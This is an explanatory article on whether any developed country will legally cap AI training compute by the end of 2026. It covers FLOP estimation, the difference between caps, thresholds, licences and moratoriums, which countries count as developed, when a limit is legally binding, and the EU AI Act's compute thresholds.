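# Will a Developed Country Legally Cap AI Training Compute by 2026? Definition, Enforcement and Odds

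## What does the question ask, and what is training compute?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers do to produce an AI model. Governments care about it because the models trained with the most compute have tended to be the most capable, and some laws already use it to identify models that deserve scrutiny. A cap would go further and forbid anyone to train a model with more than a stated amount. The question is whether the national government of any developed country will adopt and enforce such a cap by 2026.

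As of 2 December 2026, no developed country appears to have a legal cap on AI training compute in force, and that will very probably still be true at the end of the month. The evidence is firmest for the United States, where Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reported in October that no single comprehensive federal law governs AI. The nearest thing to a cap there is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covered on 23 September. It would pause work on advanced AI and permanently ban systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. On 2 December, Sanders was still urging the Senate to order a pause, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented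 threat' and 'national emergency'* reported that he plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, which is after the deadline for this question.

### The wording and the deadline

The question "Will any developed country establish a limit on compute for AI training by 2026?" comes from Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Manifold lists it next to a related question, *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity*, which concerns the hardware that a person or company may own.

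The answer depends partly on how single words in the title are read. "Any" means that one country is enough. "Country" refers to a national government, so a law passed by California or New York would not count. "Developed" requires a list of countries, which the title doesn't include. "Establish" is the least precise, because it could cover a law passed in December 2026 that takes effect in 2028, or it could require a law already in force, with penalties. The stricter reading better fits the ordinary idea of a limit, since a developer can ignore a limit that nobody can yet enforce. A trader would go by the resolution criteria on the market's page (the written rules that decide between Yes and No), which could be narrower or wider than the title.

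"By 2026" could mean that the limit had to exist before 1 January 2026, which has passed, or that the deadline is 31 December 2026. Question writers can avoid this ambiguity by using "before". The forecasting site Metaculus used "before 2026" in *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* (2023), the question from which Manifold copied its hardware market. The Metaculus question opened on 17 May 2023, had a closing date of 31 December 2025 and resolved No.

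Traders' prices are weak evidence that the training market uses the later date. One list of related questions on Manifold showed it at 17%, compared with 2% for the US hardware market and 1% for a market on voluntary Chinese compute caps whose title ends "by end of 2025". Traders may have thought that the training market had longer to run. But they may instead have thought a limit was more likely because any developed country could adopt one, and play-money markets with few traders sometimes have strange prices. On another Manifold list, a couple of the "before 2026" markets stood at 9% or 10%. The training market's stated closing date would be better evidence than these prices.

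The choice of reading barely affects the answer. The later reading allows an extra year, so a No under it is also a No under the earlier one. Under the later reading, a country could still adopt a cap in the last four weeks of December, when the United States has an outgoing Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) names AI chip exports as something the outgoing Congress might still restrict before its term ends, and treats safety rules for the most advanced models as work for the next Congress.

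### FLOP, and how to estimate a training run

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, such as an addition or a multiplication. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal paper on how regulators sort AI models, defines training compute as the total number of these operations that go into training. People write these large totals as powers of ten. For example, 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros.

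This total is easily confused with FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip or a cluster of chips can work. A cluster that sustains 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s takes about 88 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a cluster twice as fast takes 44, but the training compute is the same in both cases. The hardware market is about laws that limit the size of clusters, under which a developer could still reach a higher total by training for longer. The training market is about laws that limit the total itself, which would still let anyone own as many chips as they like.

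A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the computer shows the model a piece of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make the error a little smaller. It does this trillions of times. Developers use so much arithmetic on one model because a model with more parameters, trained on more text, can learn more patterns, and increasing either one requires more arithmetic.

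The gains from more compute are fairly regular. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted curves, now known as scaling laws, to the prediction errors of many models. They found that the error fell in proportion to compute raised to the power of roughly -0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the error by 10^-0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of some 11%. Small cuts in prediction error have gone along with large gains in what models can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) ties the growing power of AI models to the growth in data, parameters and training compute together. This link is only a tendency, because better methods can produce a stronger model from the same compute, which is a problem for any fixed legal limit.

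For an ordinary language model there is a simple estimate of the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training run. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 comes from counting what happens to each parameter each time the model processes a token:

- To make its prediction, the model multiplies by the parameter once and adds the result to a running sum. That is 2 FLOP.
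- To learn from the error, the computer works backwards through the model. It calculates how the error depends on each intermediate result and how it depends on each parameter, and the two calculations cost about 2 FLOP apiece. That is 4 more.

The estimate leaves out some smaller computations. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N must count only the parameters used.

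Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is an old model by now but a useful example because Meta published its parameter count (405 billion) and the number of tokens it was trained on (about 15.6 trillion).

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is the same. Later training runs used much more compute. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about thirteen times the Llama total. That was among the largest published estimates of its year. The leading models of 2026 may well exceed it, but the biggest American developers mostly don't publish their parameter and token counts, so outsiders have to guess the compute from the chips, electricity and time used.

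The formula also shows why parameter count is a poor substitute for operation count. One Manifold market, on whether the US government will commit to a moratorium on large training runs, includes "more than 100 billion parameters" as a possible definition of a large run. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times as much, and will very likely produce a better model.

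### Caps, thresholds, licences and moratoriums

Four different kinds of rule can use the same FLOP number, and only some of them stop anyone from training a model. News reports tend to call all of them "limits". Suppose a country is choosing among the four, and a developer there wants to repeat the Llama run at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

- **A cap** is a legal maximum. The country's law reads: no one may train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer has to shrink the run or abandon it, and no safety test or application form changes that.
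- **A threshold** is an amount above which extra duties begin. The law reads: anyone who trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must test it for dangerous abilities and send the results to a ministry. The developer does the tests, sends the results and trains the model as planned.
- **A licensing rule** forbids training above a set amount unless the government gives permission. The law reads: no one may exceed 10^25 FLOP without a permit. The developer applies and waits. If the permit comes, the run is legal at full size.
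- **A moratorium** is a temporary ban. The law reads: for the next two years, no one may start a training run above 10^25 FLOP. The developer waits for the two years to end. A moratorium can also fall on something else altogether, such as new data centres, and then it may contain no FLOP number at all.

The cap would make the Manifold question resolve Yes on any sensible reading, and the threshold would not. The moratorium and the licensing rule are harder to classify. A moratorium on training has the same effect as a cap while it lasts. The effect of a licensing rule depends on how officials run it. It amounts to a cap if they never issue a permit, but only adds paperwork if they approve every application.

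Other prediction markets draw these lines differently. Manifold's *Will a country ban advanced AI systems before 2027?* requires a binding legal prohibition and explicitly excludes licensing requirements. A Manifold market on an international moratorium is broader in one respect: it accepts strict limits on compute as well as outright halts, if their clear purpose is to prevent AI with human-level general abilities and if they are "binding or enforced, not merely advisory". A permit system might therefore count in the second market if permits were scarce enough.

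The Sanders and Casar bill shows that these types can overlap. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) describes a moratorium, with advanced AI development paused until a new federal agency is running and has set up rules and a process for reviewing models. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the same bill as in effect a permit system, in which the agency would decide which laboratories may work on advanced AI. Both descriptions can be right, because the bill would stop all laboratories first and then let the agency allow some of them to start again.

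### Why regulators look at compute

Governments worry about what an AI model might do, not about compute itself. Pistillo and colleagues give disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and the development of chemical and biological weapons as examples of how people could misuse a model. A law against those dangers has to specify which models it covers. Training compute is one way to choose them, and *Beyond FLOPs* lists others: benchmark scores, revenue, number of users, how people use the model, and number of parameters.

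Most of these measures are available only after training. A model has no users or revenue until its developer releases it, and nobody can run a benchmark on it until it exists. A rule that applies only from release comes too late to address the worry that a model could do harm, or be stolen, as soon as it is trained. Training compute, by contrast, can be estimated beforehand with a quick multiplication, because the developer must choose the number of parameters and tokens in advance to know how many chips to book and for how long. A government can therefore require notice, or refuse permission, before a run begins.

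People who do not trust the developer can also measure compute, at least roughly. Multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each and the days they ran gives an upper limit on the total, though it is harder to produce a figure that a court would accept. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), on how one party could confirm what another is doing with AI, includes the size and speed of computing resources among the facts to be confirmed.

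So far lawmakers have mostly used compute as a first filter. Pistillo and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for capability and as a "regulatory trigger" for finding the few models that warrant reports and evaluations. They cite the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order (since revoked) as rules that use it. If a threshold catches a harmless model by mistake, the developer loses some time on tests and reports, whereas a cap would stop the model from being made. The reasons for using compute as a threshold may therefore not be strong enough to justify a cap.

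The last attraction of compute as a target for regulation is that it relies on chips. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls advanced AI chips necessary for training frontier models, the most capable of their time, and proposes rewarding countries and companies that join a system of oversight with access to those chips. This depends on chips being scarce and countable, which they are to a fair extent. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe licensing records that show US approval for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. No government could keep such records for algorithms or text. However, the records don't capture all access to chips. Lau and colleagues also report that on 16 November the US Commerce Department had to issue a rule against a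 loophole through which Chinese developers rented time on restricted chips in data centres abroad.

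## Which countries count as developed?

The Manifold title refers to a "developed country", but no official list of developed countries exists. The United Nations' *Update of the regional groupings for the SDG report and database 2017* noted that there was "no agreed methodology or established practice" for distinguishing developed countries from developing ones. People therefore borrow lists made for other purposes, usually from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank or the UN's economics department. All three organizations put the United States in their top group, and none puts China there. They disagree about several smaller countries with AI ambitions, such as Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates.

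### The three lists

The IMF divides the world into "advanced economies" and "emerging market and developing economies". The April 2026 list, in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), has 43 advanced economies and 154 others. The classification is "not based on strict criteria, economic or otherwise", and size doesn't decide it. The IMF classes China as emerging even though it accounts for 19.6% of world output after adjusting for local prices, compared with 14.6% for the United States. Bulgaria is the newest advanced economy, reclassified when it adopted the euro on 1 January 2026. One table in the same document still lists it as emerging, apparently by oversight.

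The World Bank has no "developed" group, and it dropped the label "developing country" about ten years ago. The World Economic Forum (2016) quoted Umar Serajuddin, a senior economist in the Bank's statistics office, as saying that it made little sense to group Malaysia with Malawi when Malaysia had more in common with the United States. The Bank's nearest equivalent to "developed" is "high-income", which depends only on gross national income per person. This is the total income of a country's residents divided by its population, converted to dollars at an exchange rate that smooths out short-term swings.

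Each 1 July, the World Bank compares countries' income per person for the previous year with a set of cut-offs, which it adjusts for inflation. For the year to June 2026, a country counted as high-income if it earned more than $13,935 per person. The current cut-off, in use since 1 July 2026, is that figure adjusted once more for inflation. There is no limit on how many countries can be high-income.

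A country can also change income groups when its statistics are revised. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains that Jordan moved from the lower-middle to the upper-middle group this July after a recount found its economy to be nearly 10% larger than previously estimated. Togo moved up mainly because a census lowered its population estimate. Six countries changed groups in all, but none entered or left the high-income group. The Bank will next revise the groups in July 2027, so the high-income list will not change before this question's deadline.

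The United Nations' *World Economic Situation and Prospects 2026* (2026) has three groups: developed economies, economies in transition and developing economies. Its authors concede that several countries could fit in more than one, but they give each country only one place. They count 37 countries as developed:

- the United States and Canada;
- all 27 members of the European Union;
- the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Iceland;
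- Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand.

The transition group includes Russia, most other former Soviet republics and several Balkan countries. The developing group includes all remaining countries, from Chad to Singapore.

Other parts of the UN classify countries differently. In December 2021 the UN Statistics Division deleted "developed regions" and "developing regions" from its *Standard Country or Area Codes for Statistical Use*, known as M49, because UN publications were using the labels less and less. The list's remaining special groups are the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island developing states. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, still had its own developed and developing groups in its *Classifications Newsletter* (2024). Its member governments had agreed in July 2021 to move South Korea from a group of mostly African and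 Asian countries to the group for developed ones. A bet that defined "developed" by UN classification would therefore have to name the publication.

Of the UN's 37 developed countries, 34 are also classed as advanced by the IMF and high-income by the World Bank. The other three, Poland, Hungary and Romania, are high-income, but the IMF classes them as emerging. The 34 include every member of the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Italy, the United Kingdom and Canada), along with South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. Any of the 34 would clearly count as a developed country if it adopted a nationwide cap.

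### The countries in dispute

The table covers eight places that matter for AI and whose status as developed people might question. The last column assumes that the country adopts a binding, nationwide cap and that no other country does. The World Bank income groups are from July 2025, as reprinted in the UN report. They are still current because none of the eight was among the six countries that changed groups this year.

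| Country | IMF | World Bank | United Nations | If it alone adopted a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Advanced | High-income | Developed | Yes on every list |
| Taiwan | Advanced | High-income | Developing | Yes on the IMF and World Bank lists, provided that Taiwan counts as a country |
| Singapore | Advanced | High-income | Developing | Yes on the IMF and World Bank lists |
| Israel | Advanced | High-income | Developing | Yes on the IMF and World Bank lists |
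| United Arab Emirates | Emerging | High-income | Developing | Yes on the World Bank list only |
| Saudi Arabia | Emerging | High-income | Developing | Yes on the World Bank list only |
| Russia | Emerging | High-income | In transition | Yes on the World Bank list only |
| China | Emerging | Upper-middle-income | Developing | No on every list |

All three lists now put South Korea in the top group, although its status used to be less clear, as the UNCTAD change suggests. China clearly does not count as developed, so a Chinese cap would leave this question at No, even though it would be very important for AI.

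For the other six, somebody has to choose a list. The IMF's is probably the closest to what people ordinarily mean by "developed". The World Bank's list is based only on income, so it includes countries that became rich quickly by selling oil, such as Guyana. The UN's list errs in the other direction. It classifies Singapore as a developing economy, which few people who have been there would do, although the same annex also puts it in the high-income group and, a page later, among the small island developing states. The IMF's list has its own oddities, such as leaving out Poland, and they are hard to defend because the list lacks criteria. But it includes Singapore, Israel and Taiwan and excludes Russia and Saudi Arabia, which is how most traders would sort them.

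A market creator might instead accept a country that appears in the top group of any list. In practice that means using the World Bank's list, because it includes nearly every country in the other two top groups. A creator who wanted to avoid arguments could require a country to be in the top group of all three lists, which would leave the 34 countries.

### The EU, US states and territories

Some caps could come from a body that isn't a national government, most importantly the European Union. An EU regulation becomes law in all 27 member states without a vote in any national parliament. The UN lists all 27 as developed and the IMF lists 24 as advanced, so an EU cap would fit the word "developed", but "country" and "establish" are harder to satisfy. If the EU capped training compute by regulation, large training runs would be illegal in Germany, but Germany wouldn't have established the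 limit. Its ministers would have taken part in the decision in Brussels, and they might have voted against it.

Yes seems the better answer for an EU cap, because the question seems to be about whether developers in some rich country will face a legal limit, and developers in Germany, France and Sweden all would. But it's a close call, since a strict reading of the title gives No, and a market creator could choose that answer in good faith. An EU directive would be simpler to judge. A directive obliges each member state to pass its own law, so the question would resolve Yes once the first developed member's law was in force.

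EU membership also makes it harder for a country to adopt a cap alone. One stated purpose of the AI Act is to prevent member states from adding their own restrictions on AI development unless the act allows them. If the French parliament passed a cap, a developer could challenge it as contrary to EU law. Because 27 of the UN's 37 developed countries are in the EU, fewer countries could easily adopt a cap by themselves than any of the lists suggests.

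A US state law is easier to rule out, because a state government isn't a national one. A Californian cap would not apply in Texas, where a developer could rent a data centre instead. California's legislature could try to close that gap by covering any company that does business in the state, wherever it trains its models. Such a law might change what the biggest American developers do everywhere, since most of them have their headquarters in California, but it would still be a state law. A cap in a Canadian province or an Australian state would fall short for the same reason.

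An EU cap would count because an EU regulation applies throughout at least one developed country, while a California law does not. The same test works for dependent territories, some of which appear on lists of developed economies. The IMF's 43 advanced economies include Hong Kong, Macao and Puerto Rico, but the IMF notes in a footnote that "country" doesn't always mean a state. The World Bank similarly uses the word for any territory whose authorities report separate statistics. A Hong Kong cap shouldn't count even though Hong Kong is on the IMF's list, because it is part of China and its government is not a national one. A cap in Puerto Rico wouldn't count either, because, like one in California, it would not apply throughout the United States.

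Taiwan is hard to classify. The IMF and the UN both list it as "Taiwan Province of China", and M49 has no entry for it, although it has codes for Jersey, Puerto Rico and Antarctica. But Taiwan has its own legislature, courts and police, and Beijing's laws have no force there. A cap passed in Taipei would apply everywhere Taiwan's government rules, and no higher government could overturn it. That should be enough to count Taiwan as a country when the question is whether a government will make and enforce a rule. A trader would still have to worry about Taiwan's disputed diplomatic status and the UN report's classification of it as developing.

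### Could the choice of list change the answer?

American companies have carried out most of the largest known training runs, and Chinese companies come next. Developers in a handful of other countries, such as Mistral in France, are far behind. The UN report also finds that investment in AI and clean energy is heavily concentrated in a few major economies. The United States is in the top group on all three lists and China is not in it on any of them, so the choice of list doesn't change how the two countries where a cap would have the greatest effect are classified.

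The Gulf states are a partial exception. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building very large data centres, in part for American developers, and a cap in either country could one day restrict a frontier training run. But both governments are spending heavily to attract this work, so they have little reason to forbid the largest and most prestigious training runs.

Countries without big developers matter too, because a cap would count even if it restrained nobody. Iceland could ban training above 10^26 FLOP tomorrow at almost no cost to its economy, and the ban would count. Such a symbolic cap is the main way a small country could produce a surprise. But Iceland, New Zealand, Malta and Estonia are already among the 34 countries on every list, so adding Singapore or Israel makes the pool of possible surprises only slightly larger.

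Neither the choice of list nor the EU's status is likely to decide the bet by 31 December. The list would matter only if at least one of the six disputed countries in the table adopted a cap and none of the 34 did. That country would have four weeks to draft, pass and bring into force a kind of law that no developed country appears to have. The EU's status could matter more, because a single regulation would cover 27 countries, but EU regulations normally take a year or more to get from proposal to law.

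## When is a compute limit legally binding?

A compute limit is legally binding when someone with the authority to make it law has done so, it has taken effect, and a court or regulator can punish a developer who exceeds it. Bills, company pledges, and signed but unratified treaties do not qualify.

### The six steps

For the purposes of this question, a limit should pass six steps.

1. **A national authority with the power to make the rule has issued it.** This could be a parliament passing a statute, a ministry issuing a regulation, or a president making an emergency order. The form matters little. Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives* accepts statutes, agency rules, executive orders and court-enforced orders alike, but not proposals or threats. The power matters more, because a court can strike down an order that a minister had no authority to make.
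2. **It applies nationwide.** This rules out a Californian cap. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) excludes state-level rules for a similar US question.
3. **It forbids training above a stated amount.** A threshold that only triggers tests or reports fails this step.
4. **It applies to AI training.** A limit on chips or electricity is a limit on something else. The motive doesn't matter. If a country capped training runs to save power, that would still be a cap on AI training. Some questions do ask about motive: Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* counts only requirements intended to prevent harm from what a model can do in general.
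5. **It is in force.** Laws often start months or years after they pass, to give companies and regulators time to prepare. Until the start date, a developer can lawfully exceed the limit.
6. **It has a penalty, and a body able to apply it.** A limit without a penalty is advice. A fine isn't much better if the only agency that could impose it doesn't exist yet.

Most arguments about a real law would be over permits, start dates and enforcement, and the test can reasonably be read strictly or leniently on those points. On the strict reading, the law must ban the training run outright, have taken effect by 31 December, and carry penalties that the government hasn't suspended. On the lenient reading, a permit system counts if nobody can realistically get a permit, a law counts as soon as it passes, and the government need not enforce the penalties.

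### Does anyone have to be punished?

A cap should count as enforced if the government has the power to take offenders to court, even if it hasn't done so. Only a few developers can afford the largest training runs, and if they all obeyed the cap there would never be a case. And if a cap took effect in December, there would hardly be time to fine anyone by the end of the month. The RAND Forecasting Initiative similarly counts a rule whose effective date falls before the deadline, even if enforcement comes later.

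A law that the government openly declines to enforce is harder to judge. This happened with the American law that required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app by 19 January 2025. Two days before the deadline, Miller, Boak and colleagues (2025) reported that President Biden would leave enforcement to his successor. According to *The TikTok ban that wasn't* (Rozenshtein, 2025), app stores and cloud companies that kept serving TikTok faced penalties of $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for 170 million users. The app went offline for about twelve hours and returned after Donald Trump's team gave informal assurances. Once in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and then kept extending the order (Rozenshtein, 2025).

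The law still had some effect. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until February, when the attorney general promised in a letter that they would face no liability. That promise may not protect them from a later president, and Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, called relying on it "a remarkably risky bet".

Bettors on Polymarket, a prediction market that uses real money, staked almost $120 million on whether the United States would ban TikTok before May 2025. DL News' *Polymarket bettors rebel over prediction market’s call on TikTok closure in US* reports that the bet paid out as Yes because the law had taken effect, and the people who settled it considered enforcement irrelevant. The losers objected that a ban requires some act of enforcement. Under the rules copied in Struct's *TikTok banned again before May*, a later Polymarket bet depended on whether a ban would become "legally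 enforceable for any amount of time" after 22 January, and Trump's order counted as a delay that had to end first. The last trades listed there priced No at 99.9 cents on the dollar, so traders expected this bet to resolve as No even though the same unenforced law had settled the first as Yes.

If a government suspended a compute cap in this way, developers could exceed it with official approval, so the cap should fail the strict reading but would pass the lenient one.

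### Permits, temporary bans and exemptions

A permit system passes the lenient reading only if officials refuse every applicant. A law that took effect in November 2026 would have almost no record of decisions by the deadline, so a trader would have to look at the conditions for a permit. A well-funded developer can buy insurance and pay for a safety test, but a law that demanded proof that a model will never cause harm would amount to a ban, because no developer can prove that.

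Prediction market rules can be inconsistent about whether licensing counts as a heavy restriction. Manifold's *Will any country officially ban or heavily restrict the use of advanced* counts "mandatory licensing with severe limitations" if it effectively prevents widespread commercial use, but a note further down the page excludes licensing schemes.

A temporary moratorium counts under both readings if it forbids training above a stated amount, because the Manifold title doesn't require the limit to be permanent. Manifold's export-control market likewise counts an order that the government later withdraws. The moratorium must still last some minimum time, because large training runs take months and a two-day halt would delay a run without limiting its size. A moratorium on "frontier models" that gives no FLOP figure probably counts only if the legal definition of a frontier model depends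 on training compute.

A cap that exempts the armed forces should count too. Governments often exempt their own military from technology laws, and private companies carry out the largest known training runs. But an exemption for any company with a defence contract could be too wide, because it might free most of the developers the cap was meant to restrain. A cap that bound only government agencies should not count, because private developers could ignore it.

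### Binding and effective caps

If a country banned training above 10^30 FLOP and had a regulator that could impose large fines, the cap would be binding but not effective, because it would change nothing that developers do today. The limit is 2,000 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. If a 2026 model used ten times as much compute as Grok 4, its developer could still legally make the next run 200 times larger. A cluster fast enough to repeat the Llama 3.1 training run in 88 days would need more than 6,000 years to reach 10^30 FLOP.

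The cap could start to restrict training later without any change to the law. Epoch AI found that the compute used for the largest training runs grew at least fourfold a year up to 2024. If compute grew fourfold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run would reach 10^30 FLOP around the start of 2031.

A limit can also be effective without being legally binding. If the biggest developers all promised to stay below 10^26 FLOP and kept that promise, they would give up training runs the size of Grok 4, which the 10^30 law would allow.

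The question is about a legal limit, so the 10^30 law should count on both readings and the promise shouldn't count on either. But a cap as high as 10^50 FLOP wouldn't constrain anyone in practice, and a market creator could fairly refuse to count it.

### Pledges and treaties

A voluntary pledge is not legally binding because no public authority issued it and the company can usually withdraw it without penalty. Manifold's export-control market similarly excludes developers' own policies, including decisions not to offer models in certain countries.

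A treaty can bind a government only after the process described in the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. Negotiators first "adopt" the treaty, which only settles its text. Headlines about adoption can mislead readers, because a parliament that adopts a statute has usually made law. Governments then sign. If the treaty requires ratification, signing shows only that a government is willing to continue the process, although it must not act in bad faith to defeat the treaty's purpose. By ratifying, the government consents to be bound.

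Even then, the treaty may not be in force. DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, defines entry into force as the moment a treaty becomes legally binding. A treaty among many countries often enters into force only after a fixed number of them have consented, which can take a long time. A 1986 convention on treaties with international organizations had still not entered into force when the UN published its guide in 1999.

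Once in force, a treaty mainly creates duties between governments. A developer would normally face a fine only after its own country passed a law implementing the treaty. According to the UN guide, ratification gives governments time to pass such a law. Summit declarations are weaker still. Governments often choose the word "declaration" to show that they don't intend to be legally bound, as they did at Rio in 1992.

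### Four invented cases

All four countries in the table count as developed on every list, so only the law itself is in doubt.

| Invented case | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| **New Zealand** has banned training above 10^30 FLOP for two years, starting on 1 December 2026. The ban exempts the armed forces, and a regulator can fine offenders. Nobody has broken it. | Yes | Yes |
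| **Canada** passes a 10^26 FLOP cap on 15 December, with fines and a regulator. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. | No, because it isn't in force | Yes, because it has passed |
| **Japan** has required a permit for training above 10^26 FLOP since 1 November, with fines for offenders. The ministry must refuse every application until it has written safety standards, and it has no deadline for writing them. | No, because the law provides for permits | Yes, because nobody can get one |
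| **South Korea** has signed a treaty with a 10^26 FLOP cap but hasn't ratified it. Its largest developers promise to respect the cap in the meantime. | No | No |

New Zealand counts as a Yes even though its law restrains nobody, while South Korea counts as a No even though its developers may be limiting their compute. This is awkward, but it follows from asking about law. Japan has a stronger claim to a Yes than Canada because on New Year's Eve a Japanese developer could not lawfully exceed 10^26 FLOP, whereas a Canadian developer could.

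### Who decides a close call?

On Manifold, whoever created a market decides how it resolves and may use their own judgement. The site expects creators to clarify vague criteria and, under its *Guidance for running a market*, not to exploit technicalities in their own markets. Moderators overturn decisions only in exceptional cases. Under Manifold's published instructions, they should leave a decision alone if it is defensible, "even if poorly". If the creator has disappeared and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must agree unanimously on an answer. Otherwise they cancel the market and traders get their stakes back.

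Metaculus staff resolve the site's questions, and Metaculus compares the resolution criteria to a legal contract, in which the written text overrides any background information. Instead of Yes or No, a question can resolve as "Ambiguous" or "Annulled". "Ambiguous" is for unclear facts, for example if reports conflicted about whether a cap had taken effect. "Annulled" is for questions that are unclear even when the facts are known, which might happen if a country created a permit system and the question didn't mention permits.

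Real-money prediction sites can apply their rules very literally. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, staff decide how bets resolve at Kalshi, while the owners of a cryptocurrency vote at Polymarket. In January 2026 American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, but a Polymarket bet on a US invasion resolved No because the rules required an offensive intended to take control of territory. Two sites can also resolve bets on the same event differently. Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) reports that Polymarket counted Cardi B's dancing at the Super Bowl as a performance, while Kalshi in effect gave refunds.

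If a law like the Canadian or Japanese one passed in December, the creator of the training market could defend resolving it either way, and Manifold's moderators would probably let either decision stand. Traders would be betting on the creator's reading of "establish" as much as on the law, so it would be worth asking the creator about permits and start dates before the market closes.

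## Do the compute thresholds in existing laws limit training?

Step 3 of the six-step test requires a law that forbids training above a stated amount of compute, and no developed country appears to have one. Laws in the European Union, South Korea and some US states do set FLOP thresholds, but these trigger duties such as assessing risks and publishing safety plans. Since August, the European Commission has been able to take a model off the EU market, which is the closest any of these laws comes to a power to stop training.

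### The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) on those with "systemic risk", roughly those that are among the most advanced and could do harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model is this advanced if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026.

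Suppose a developer wants to repeat the Llama run at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and sell the model in Europe. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what it has to do:

1. Before the main training run starts, the developer estimates the total compute.
2. Because the estimate is over the threshold, it notifies the Commission within two weeks. The notice gives the figure to two significant digits and explains how the developer worked it out.
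3. It tests the model, assesses and reduces the risks, reports serious incidents and protects the model against theft. These duties last for as long as the model is in development or use.

The developer doesn't have to wait for an answer before it starts training. If its estimate had been just below 10^25, it would have to keep counting compute, because later fine-tuning could push the total over the threshold.

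A developer can also argue that its model is an exception. It has to show that the model won't match the most advanced ones, for example by forecasting its benchmark scores. The duties still apply while the Commission decides. Promising good safeguards doesn't help, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still has the risks they are meant to reduce. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can put the model in the systemic-risk class anyway and fine the company.

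The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine model developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million.

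The Act has a number, a regulator and serious penalties, and it is in force in 27 countries. Apart from the question of whether the EU counts as a "country", it fails only step 3. But that step matters most, because a cap at the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would make it illegal to train any model above it in the EU. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is fifty times the threshold.

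The threshold may still make some training runs smaller. A company with few lawyers might stop at 9 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the extra duties. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold partly to spare their own firms the burden. But a company that stopped there would be making a business decision, because it could lawfully continue.

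### The lower figure, and whether either could change

The Commission's guidelines also use a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to decide which models count as general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training took more compute than that and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because that is the compute typically used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

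A model's capabilities still matter more than its training compute. The guidelines give the example of a chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP, which is above the threshold but isn't general-purpose because it only plays chess. A model that only transcribes speech is excluded for the same reason.

Crossing 10^23 triggers lighter duties than crossing 10^25. The developer must write technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The guidelines aren't binding on developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

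Neither number appears to have changed. The Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but in April it still hadn't committed to an update. In July the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which mostly delayed other duties, and the threshold in Article 51 stayed at 10^25.

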